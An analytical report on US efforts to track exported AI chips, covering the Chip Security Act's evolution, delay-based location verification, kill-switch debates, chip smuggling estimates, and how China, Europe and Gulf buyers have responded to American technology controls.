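AI chips are the processors that train and run AI models, and the US company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China and several other countries since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security is the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. The stated aim of its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is to stop certain foreign actors from using American-based computing power to threaten national security.

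The policy depends on China being unable to make equally good chips. FDD Action (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, who estimates that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. FDD Action campaigns for tighter controls, so it had reason to pick a striking figure. But even a much smaller gap would give Chinese companies a strong motive to buy smuggled chips.

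Smugglers may have brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate cited in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). That would be enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The figure is very uncertain because researchers have to use statistical models to estimate the smuggling that hasn't been exposed. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, which together set a minimum. If half the trade is hidden, the true total is twice what investigators have found, and if 90% is hidden, it is ten times as much.

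AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia in six months through one Indian pharmaceutical company.

The long supply chain for AI chips helps smugglers. Factories outside the United States make most of the AI chips that American companies sell abroad, and a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching a data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security looks for diversion in trade records, intelligence reports and tips, and sometimes sends officials to visit buyers. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Each device tracks one delivery, but Congress wants a check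 that covers chips after they are installed.

### Audits, licences and shutdown functions

The debate over "tracking" chips covers five mechanisms, which give the supplier or the US government very different amounts of power.

An on-site audit does not require any function built into the chip. An inspector visits the data centre where the chips are supposed to be, counts them and compares them with the export records.

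In a company attestation, the data centre's operator formally confirms at intervals that it can account for every chip. This is cheaper than sending an inspector, but only as reliable as the operator.

In a signal-based location check, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. The reply time gives a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Policy papers call this ping-based or delay-based location verification.

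Under a renewable licence, a chip would hold a digital permit, signed by its designer or a government, that covered a set period or amount of computing. When the permit ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until it got a new one. This is a research proposal, and no US export rule requires it. In 2024, RAND, a US think tank, examined a version called offline licensing, in which the owner could load a new permit without connecting the chip to the internet.

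A remote shutdown function lets someone other than the owner stop the chip by sending a command. The chip keeps running if no command is sent, whereas a chip with a renewable licence stops unless the licence is renewed. If the supplier went bankrupt, for example, only the chip with the renewable licence would eventually stop.

Audits, attestations and location checks only produce information. Officials who learn that a chip is missing still have to investigate, prosecute someone or refuse the buyer's next export licence. If the chip needed a renewable licence to run, or had a shutdown function, the supplier or the government could stop it directly. US officials fear that Chinese manufacturers have the same power over inverters.

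### How timing a reply limits a chip's location

In a signal-based check, a server sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in the chip and returns the result. The server verifies the signature to confirm that the reply came from that chip, and measures how long the exchange took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km a second. If the reply arrives after t seconds, the signal has travelled at most ct kilometres, where c is the speed of light. It had to go there and back, so the chip can be at most half that far away:

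distance ≤ ct/2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore in 5 milliseconds, it is at most 300,000 × 0.005 / 2 = 750 km away, where 300,000 km per second is the speed of light and the division by 2 accounts for the round trip. No signal can travel faster than light, so this limit holds whatever route the signal took. The chip is therefore not in China, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. It is probably well under 750 km from the server, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables rarely run straight.

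If a chip takes 40 milliseconds to reply, it could be up to 6,000 km away, a range that includes Beijing, but it could also be in the next building on a congested network. The check can therefore show that a chip is outside China, but officials need other evidence to show that it is inside.

The 750 km circle around Singapore also contains Kuala Lumpur and a large part of Sumatra, so this reply would not confirm that the chip was in Singapore. A faster reply, or replies to several servers in different places, would narrow the area. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from a US think tank that helped to popularise the method, concedes that it is much less precise than GPS but argues that it is harder to falsify and precise enough for export controls.

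The method works best with a trusted server near each group of authorised chips. A chip in Frankfurt that responds only to a server in Singapore will always appear too far away to pass the check. Data centres that keep their chips off the internet for security reasons would need a different check.

Chips that fail to reply in time for innocent reasons could take up a lot of officials' time. If American companies had a million chips abroad and 1% of them replied too late or not at all in a given month because of network faults or maintenance, the government would have 10,000 chips to ask about, nearly all of them where they should be. Officials would still have to follow up, although many of the chips would probably be in the same few data centres, which would make the work easier.

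### CSET's comparison of methods

*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most detailed public comparison of tracking methods. It covers physical, mail and video inspections, inventory management tools, and several ways of locating a chip electronically, including GPS and signal timing. It evaluates whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

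Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and signal-based checks met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also hard to verify or inaccurate. CSET recommended that the government initially accept any method that meets all four, so that companies can choose.

The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Signal-based checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. The scenarios all share one model's assumptions about how smuggling works, so their number is weaker evidence than it may seem. The direction of the result is still believable because every inspection needs people on site, while repeating a signal check costs very little once the software and servers exist.

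Feldgoise was more cautious about what either method would achieve. Signal-based checks have "serious limitations", and CSET sees inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results. Location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise said nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. The study therefore supports signal-based checks as a better tool than inspections for finding missing chips, but it doesn't establish that they would greatly reduce the number smuggled.

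### The Chip Security Act from May 2025 to March 2026

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bipartisan Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes its main requirement as adding "chip security mechanisms" to high-performance AI chips before export. The bill would also have required exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

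According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the original bill also directed the Commerce Department to study whether chips needed further mechanisms, including ones that could check what a chip was computing, reduce its performance or act as a kill switch. The bill did not require a kill switch, but opponents who said Congress was considering one were right at the time.

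The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from that July, then loosened the main requirement. It extended the deadline from 180 days to one year and required chips to be "secured by" a mechanism rather than "outfitted with" one. The new phrase can cover a door lock or an inspector's visit as well as a function in the chip.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill in March 2026, though accounts of the vote count differ. Just before the vote, FDD Action told supporters that the bill would require advanced chips to have location verification before export. The committee's text gave the Commerce Department more choice, because it also counted periodic audits as a security mechanism.

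Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objected that periodic audits, unlike nuclear inspections, need not be random or at short notice. Rehman, who admits to having no legal experience, also thought the deadlines were far too long for a field that changes as fast as AI. The point about audits seems right, although the department could require surprise visits in its own rules.

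### What the June 2026 text would require

In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a full version of the bill as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill, the NDAA. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives the Commerce Department 210 days after the law takes effect to report to Congress on which mechanisms are feasible and what they would cost. The department must propose rules within 270 days and issue final ones within a year.

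Exported chips would then need a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them to a destination of concern. These destinations are countries under a US arms embargo and any others the department names. On-site audits, company attestations and signal-based checks would all qualify, as would any other method the department thinks can show with significant confidence that a chip has not been diverted.

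The conditions for attestations favour American companies. Under the text, attestations would come mainly from businesses headquartered in the United States, or their subsidiaries, that keep continuous control of the chips and handle their repair and disposal. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia could probably meet these conditions. A Malaysian company that bought the same chips would need the department to find it reliable, and might otherwise face inspections or signal-based checks. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies, depending on the risk of diversion.

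The requirements would cover only chips designed or marketed for data centres, so most gaming cards would be exempt. Ordinary central processors and chips used inside the United States would also be exempt. The department could not use the law to require a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, so a signal-based check would have to work through software or firmware.

Under the text, the department could also keep a record of where each covered chip is and who is using it, and require companies in the supply chain to provide that information. If a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, the final rules could require a report to the government, after a reasonable time for repairs. The department would review the system after two years and could later add stronger mechanisms.

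Two provisions address possible objections from foreign buyers. The department would have to explain how the rules apply in countries that require data to stay within their borders, and allow flexibility where local law calls for it. It could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and enough foreign chips were available without them. Before granting a waiver, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis, so it could not easily grant one based only on a complaint from Nvidia.

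### The clause on kill switches

By June the bill's approach to shutdown functions had changed. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, nothing in the section directs the commerce secretary to "require any chip security mechanisms that may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only in certain places. The clause would presumably also cover renewable licences, because a chip would not function properly once its licence expired.

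*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the AI safety advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. This overstates the clause, which provides only that the law does not order the secretary to require a kill switch. The clause does not bar the secretary from requiring one, and another part of the same list preserves the department's other powers under export control law. The clause also does not stop chip companies from building in a shutdown function voluntarily.

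The clause would still probably make a court sceptical if the department cited this law as its authority for a kill switch, since Congress explicitly said it was not asking for one. But a flat prohibition would have been easy to write and would have given foreign buyers considerably more assurance.

### The defence bill of December 2026

In July, congressional supporters moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export control measures to the NDAA. Beijing condemned the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its version of the NDAA later that month.

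The negotiated text of 8 December includes the Chip Security Act, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). A year earlier, Nvidia had led a successful lobbying campaign, backed by the White House, to remove a different chip measure from the defence bill. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had now just faced hostile questions in the Senate about whether the company had knowingly helped chips reach China. Prosecutors were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought from Nvidia, for suspected smuggling. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

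*美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper Busan Ilbo, says the tracking provision would require a security mechanism on exported data-centre AI chips to verify that nobody has diverted them. It adds that the requirement could apply to chips that South Korean companies buy, so it would affect businesses in a US military ally as well as suspected smugglers.

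Neither Busan Ilbo nor Shepardson and Freifeld mention the kill-switch clause when describing the December text. It is therefore unconfirmed whether the clause survived the negotiations, and the June wording may not become law.

As of 9 December, the bill, which also contains the ban on Chinese vehicles, was not yet law. The House could vote on it that week, but the Senate and the president still had to approve it. If it passes with the deadlines from June, final rules would be due around the end of 2027.

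### Whether location checks are feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, says, however, that Nvidia privately told him chip tracking was feasible. He told MIT Technology Review that the company's reaction during technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to requests to confirm it. On its own, a supporter's recollection of an unrecorded conversation would be thin evidence.

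Other evidence makes location tracking more plausible. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that lets customers monitor their chips and estimates each chip's location from how long it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. This is essentially the signal-based check that the industry association called untested three months later. Researchers have also demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. The H100 and other advanced chips can already prove their identity cryptographically. IAPS judged a software-only version feasible and relatively cheap, and Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* sets out a range of checks that the government could introduce in about a year.

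It seems clear that Nvidia can build a location check, but running a compulsory one is harder. A company that installs Nvidia's optional software wants to know where its own chips are and can restart the software if it fails, but a buyer of smuggled chips has no such interest. A compulsory system would also need servers that the government trusts, rules for handling failures and a way to deal with customers who can't connect. The association can fairly call such a system "untested", but "infeasible" looks too strong.

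The Center for Cybersecurity Policy raised a separate objection, warning that the required mechanisms could create new vulnerabilities. A chip that answers outside messages gives attackers one more function to probe, and a central record of where the world's most powerful AI chips are would be valuable to spies. Nvidia, which China had accused of hiding backdoors in its chips, publicly promised "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A signal-based check is not a backdoor, a kill switch or spyware if the owner knows about it and it reports only the timing of a reply. The record that the department could compile is more intrusive because it would link each chip to its user.

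Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location reveals too little about who uses or controls it. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers, or it might be in a group controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Even a perfectly accurate location check can't tell these apart. A Chinese company that can rent time on a chip abroad also has no need to smuggle one.

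This is a good argument against relying on location checks alone, but the US government is already addressing rented chips in other ways. The Bureau of Industry and Security rule, due for publication on 19 November, restricts exports to overseas data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The December defence bill would also require licences for some remote access. Location checks would cover the remaining problem of chips that physically go missing.

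Staffing may limit enforcement more than technology does. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained. Supporters argue that location checks would help a small staff decide where to look. That works only if the checks produce few enough false alarms for the staff to follow up, and if foreign governments let American officials visit the data centres.

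### Would tracking make exports easier?

Supporters also present location checks as a way to sell more chips. The CAIS Action Fund argues that the government must currently choose between restricting exports broadly, which pushes buyers towards Chinese chips, and approving more exports, which means accepting more smuggling. If officials could check where chips were, they could approve sales they would otherwise refuse.

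The logic is reasonable and could apply to the bureau's November rule, which requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The rule exempts American-owned companies that meet certain reporting requirements. A Malaysian company that could prove where its chips were might deserve similar treatment, since the government's stated worry is that the chips will end up elsewhere.

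But the June text doesn't guarantee the company that treatment. It only requires the commerce secretary to include any recommendations for letting chips with security mechanisms go to more countries, and the secretary could recommend nothing. The December bill would also tighten other controls by denying all licences for the most powerful chips to companies from China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, even for chips with a location check.

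A foreign buyer would therefore have to accept the check first and hope for easier licensing later. Congress could have made that more certain by writing an exemption into the law for buyers whose chips pass regular checks. Without one, supporters can only predict that future officials will choose to ease licensing, and the last two years of chip policy give buyers little reason to rely on that prediction.

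## How foreign governments and buyers respond to US access

Foreign buyers had reason to distrust American technology long before Congress considered tracking chips. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents revealed PRISM, a programme through which the NSA collected foreigners' emails and files from American internet companies.

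In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA account of how staff intercepted routers and servers on their way to foreign targets, hid surveillance devices inside, resealed the boxes and sent them on. A photograph showed them opening a box from Cisco, an American company and then the world's largest maker of network equipment. Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama to complain, and the company later offered to ship equipment for its most sensitive customers to decoy addresses. Nobody has published comparable proof of tampering with Chinese cranes or inverters, so if such revelations drive buyers away, the effect should be visible in Cisco's sales.

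### Cisco's sales in China

Cisco's orders from China fell 18% from a year earlier in the quarter that ended in October 2013, according to TahawulTech's *Cisco issues grim forecast after falling short in emerging markets*. Wolf Street's *NSA Spying Crushes US Tech Companies in Emerging Markets* (2013) reports that in the previous quarter Cisco's business had fallen only 6% in China and had grown 19% in India. Orders in the October quarter also fell 18% in India and Mexico, 25% in Brazil and 30% in Russia, so the decline was not unique to China, although its timing looks like a reaction to news of NSA spying.

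The NSA had spied on the leaders of Brazil and Mexico too, so anger might explain some of the declines there. But many emerging-market currencies had weakened that summer, which made American equipment more expensive, and Cisco was replacing some of its main products. IBM reported a 9% fall in emerging-market revenue, which Fortune (2013) attributed largely to a shift in China's economic policies. Fortune also mentioned speculation that China was retaliating for US limits on Huawei.

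Chambers told analysts that surveillance was a factor in China but not the major one across emerging markets. Rob Lloyd, Cisco's head of sales, said surveillance was not having a material impact but was making customers "stop and then rethink decisions". The executives had reason to reassure investors, though they could also have blamed the NSA for a bad quarter.

Later accounts were less careful. Business Insider's *New Report Shows Edward Snowden Is Seriously Damaging U.S. Tech Firms* repeated a claim that Cisco expected to lose roughly 10% of its quarterly revenue to the "Snowden effect". The figure appears to come from Cisco's November 2013 forecast of an 8–10% fall, which the company had blamed mainly on weak demand in developing countries and changes to its products.

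The evidence from China is stronger for 2014. By August, Cisco's revenue had fallen 23% in China, compared with 13% in Brazil, according to *Cisco Under Siege* (2014) on the trade blog Telecom Ramblings. Reuters later found that Cisco had 60 products on the Chinese central government's approved purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014, while the list grew by more than 2,000 products, almost all of them Chinese. Cisco clearly lost government business, but a government that wanted to promote local suppliers would have made the same changes.

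The damage to Cisco as a whole was modest. Its annual revenue fell by about 3% in the 2014 financial year, to $47.1 billion, and passed its earlier level the following year.

### The forecasts of lost cloud revenue

The largest estimates of the damage were for cloud computing, where customers store data and run software on a provider's servers. In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, forecast that US cloud companies could lose $22–35 billion by 2016 (ITIF 2013). It assumed they would lose a modest share of the foreign market to local rivals. In a survey that summer by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 10% of foreign respondents said they had cancelled a project with an American provider.

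Forrester's *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects* estimated that IT service providers could lose up to $180 billion, or a quarter of their revenue, but only if customers cared more about government spying than about the business benefits of the cloud.

Most foreign buyers evidently did not leave American cloud providers after the Snowden disclosures. Amazon's cloud business, the largest, grew from about $3 billion in revenue in 2013 to $12 billion in 2016. European providers' share of their own market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, according to Synergy Research, which tracks the industry. American companies might have grown even faster without Snowden, but local rivals never took over their business, contrary to the forecast.

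Many German companies disliked American surveillance, but few would pay much to avoid it. From 2016 Microsoft offered a separate German cloud in which a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom controlled access to customers' data, so that Microsoft could not hand the data over alone. The service cost more than Microsoft's ordinary cloud and had fewer features. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for it in 2018 because there was too little demand.

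Some US companies did lose foreign business. Business Insider reported that the web-hosting company Servint had lost more than half of its overseas clients and that the German government was ending a contract with Verizon. In December 2013, Brazil chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's in a deal worth about $4.5 billion. An unnamed Brazilian official told Reuters that US spying had ruined the Americans' chances, though the government publicly cited price, performance and technology transfer.

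ITIF (2015) said that the cost would "likely far exceed" $35 billion because the whole technology sector had suffered, not just cloud computing. It supported this with examples rather than a new total. In the accompanying report, *Beyond the USA Freedom Act*, Castro and McQuinn (2015) also accused other countries of using anger over surveillance as cover for protectionism. If that is right, American companies would have lost some of those sales anyway.

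### China summons Nvidia

It is also hard to tell how much of China's response to chip tracking comes from fear and how much from protectionism. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The Trump administration had blocked H20 sales in April and allowed them again about two weeks before the summons.

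Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the Chinese regulator's statement on why it summoned Nvidia. The regulator said that Nvidia's chips had recently been exposed as having serious security issues. It also said that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions, as the Chip Security Act would require, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already "mature". The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks of vulnerabilities and backdoors and to submit supporting documents.

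The regulator did not name the experts, describe a flaw or publish a test. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) also gave no technical details. American supporters of the tracking bill had publicly expressed confidence in the technology. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, quotes Bill Foster, the bill's cosponsor, as saying "I know that we have the technical tools" to keep powerful AI technology out of the wrong hands. But this does not show that engineers had already put a tracker in the H20, and the bill's supporters would have had less reason to seek it if the chip already contained one that worked.

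Chinese officials had grounds for concern about future chips. A week before the summons, the White House had published an AI Action Plan that recommended exploring the use of "new and existing location verification features". China's Ministry of State Security had warned on 21 July that foreign chips might contain backdoors and suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic ones.

State media then went further than the regulator. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, claimed that Nvidia could use a hardware backdoor to build a remote shutdown into its chips. People's Daily demanded that Nvidia provide "convincing security proofs", according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. Nvidia could hardly satisfy that demand, since no test can rule out every hidden function. A reader commenting on Schneier (2025),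 *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quoted Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst, who was sceptical of the backdoor claim because the announcement contained so little detail.

A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the maximum fine for a company under the relevant provisions at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The greater threat to Nvidia was a formal cybersecurity review. The American memory chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, seven weeks after it began. The regulator said it had found security problems but never published the details. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products, and private companies became wary of them too. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because that business had never recovered. Micron's case is thus much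 better evidence of lost sales than the fall in Cisco's orders.

### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia denied the accusation the same day, saying its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. On 5 August its security chief, David Reber, published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He aimed much of it at US policymakers, arguing that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would damage trust in American technology.

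Reber's main example was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993. The government would have held a copy of each chip's key. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and Reber argued that the government's access had also put users off. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

Reber also distinguished a hardware kill switch from optional software that the customer controls, such as a phone's remote wipe. This did not rule out the location software that Nvidia had built by December 2025. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on customers being free to refuse the software, which a compulsory location check would not allow.

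The statement was a promise and contained no test results. A Chinese buyer who didn't trust Nvidia had no more reason to accept it than an American carrier had to accept Huawei's assurances. But Nvidia has a strong commercial motive to keep the promise, because engineers could find a hidden shutdown function and foreign customers would hear about it.

### What Chinese companies were allowed to buy

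In the weeks around the summons, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government or national security work. Advisor Perspectives (2025), which republished a Bloomberg report, described the notices as guidance rather than a ban. Officials asked companies why they needed the H20 when Chinese chips were available, and whether they had found any security problems in it.

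Accounts conflict on how far the regulator went. The Information reported in August that it had ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend purchases of Nvidia chips over data security concerns. The following month, Reuters' sources said officials had questioned companies but not told them to stop, according to The Standard's *Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy*. Four people involved said the companies still wanted the chips because Huawei and its Chinese competitor Cambricon could not supply enough. Engineers at Chinese firms also thought Nvidia's chips performed better.

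Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025) reported that in September the regulator told companies to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Here too the lost sales are hard to count. Bloomberg said several companies had planned to order tens of thousands, but The Standard's *Nvidias new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favour with major firms* described demand as tepid. Investment banks had expected Nvidia to make 1.5 to 2 million.

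President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. Within weeks, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million. Chinese customs officials at first told shipping agents that the chips could not enter the country. In late January 2026, Beijing approved purchases of more than 400,000 by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, subject to conditions, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidias H200*. One source said the terms were so restrictive that customers were not yet placing firm orders. MLex's *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026) reported that buyers had to purchase Nvidia and domestic chips in a fixed ratio.

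Permission from both governments led to few deliveries. The United States had cleared ten Chinese buyers by May, but Nvidia had delivered no H200s, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Shipments were still negligible in mid-July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first H200s reached buyers in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

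By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. If an H200 sells for $30,000, the chips in Hong Kong were worth about $18 billion.

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia also left Chinese data centre revenue out of its next forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

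Export licences are therefore a poor guide to sales. Two days later, a House committee released records of US approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips bound for China, but the chips were marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026).

### Fear of tracking or protection for Chinese chipmakers

Beijing had a strong reason to limit Nvidia's sales apart from any worry about tracking, because money that Alibaba spends on H200s does not go to Huawei. Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were concerned about both tracking and Huawei's sales. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, thought that Beijing was using regulatory uncertainty to create a captive market just large enough to absorb Huawei's output, while still letting companies buy the Nvidia chips they needed.

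The timing supports Heim. China's push for domestic chips began before the tracking proposals, so they cannot have caused it. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials were urging companies to choose domestic chips over the H20, eight months before the Chip Security Act was introduced in Congress. China had also set energy efficiency standards that the H20 did not meet.

The conditions on the H200 support the same conclusion. Requiring a company to buy Chinese chips as well does not make an Nvidia chip safer, and neither does keeping it in a data centre abroad, where Chinese inspectors have less control over it. AsiaOne, citing The Information, reports that officials wanted companies to use their limited H200s for training AI models and to prefer Chinese chips for running them. That division fits what Chinese chips can do better than it fits any difference in the risk of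 spying.

Security still explains part of the policy. The guidance on the H20 was strictest for government and national security work, where a backdoor would do the most harm. Nvidia said China had never relied on American chips for that work. Beijing had earlier placed similar restrictions on Teslas and iPhones at some sensitive sites, although Huawei, among others, gained from them.

Dependence on US supply is also a security reason to buy Chinese chips, whether or not US chips contain backdoors. The United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025 with an ordinary licensing decision, and a company that had built its services around the chip could do nothing about it. US officials then made the dependence sound deliberate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly described the H20 as an outdated chip whose sale would help hold back Huawei, and Geopolitechs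 noted that Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose sharply afterwards. A government could reasonably want domestic suppliers after hearing that.

Beijing most likely wanted to reduce its dependence on Nvidia anyway and used the American tracking proposals as a convenient public justification. The proposals probably made the restrictions easier to defend and may have made them somewhat stricter, but they do not account for most of the lost sales. Chinese companies kept trying to buy, and by October ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500, at a total list price of over $35 billion.

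### Fighter jets and email in Europe

European governments began to ask similar questions about the United States, an ally, in March 2025, after the Trump administration paused military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine. Several of them fly or have ordered the F-35, an American fighter jet. A spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt told the newspaper Bild that a kill switch in the aircraft was "more than just a rumour". He offered no technical evidence, and the Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme denied that the aircraft had one. Belgium's chief of defence also said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft.

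Nobody disputes that F-35 operators depend on American spare parts, software updates and data files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars, but the debate over a kill switch drew attention away from this. If Washington withheld these supplies, the jets would gradually wear out, as a ZPMC crane would without parts, and become more vulnerable in combat.

Countries made different decisions about buying the F-35 after the debate. Britain announced an order for 12 in June 2025. Spain dropped its interest in August in favour of European aircraft, which also suited its policy of spending defence money in Europe. Denmark announced in October that it would buy 16 more, although Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired its parliament's defence committee, had publicly regretted his part in choosing the F-35. For countries that already had F-35s, switching would have meant paying for a second fleet, with its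 own pilots and spare parts.

A dispute at the International Criminal Court in The Hague involved an actual loss of service. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, whose office had sought arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped serving the court. Both accounts can be true, because Microsoft did not deny that Khan had been disconnected. It is still unclear from their statements whether Microsoft or the court closed the account.

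An email provider can always close an account, so this required no backdoor. That October, the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German government. The contract covered only about 1,800 workstations, but the switch is one of the clearest cases of a customer leaving an American supplier because of US political power over that supplier.

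Governments also changed their purchasing rules. In October 2025 the European Commission published a framework for scoring cloud providers on sovereignty, including their exposure to foreign law and their control over their supply chains, and applied it to a tender worth up to €180 million. Unlike the European limits on Chinese inverters, the framework does not bar suppliers by nationality, so an American company can still compete if it gives up enough control to a European partner. In January 2026 the French government said its departments would replace Microsoft Teams and Zoom with a state-built video service by 2027.

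American companies will lose some public contracts because of these measures. But Synergy estimates that American providers still had about 70% of the European cloud market in 2025, so the measures had not yet reached most private customers. The measures also concern aircraft and office software, which have European alternatives, whereas European data centres have no local substitute for Nvidia's best chips.

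### Security terms in the Gulf

Buyers in the Gulf accepted American conditions before they got the chips. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi with close ties to the ruling family, had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies. Under pressure from Washington, it sold those investments and agreed to remove the equipment. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, under a security agreement that the US and UAE governments supported.

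In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a partnership that Reuters reported could let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About a fifth would go to the Emirati company G42, and the rest to American companies' data centres in the country. The Emirates promised to align their security rules with American ones, prevent diversion of the chips, and invest in data centres in the United States.

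The first approvals took months. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The department said it had attached rigorous security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish them in detail.

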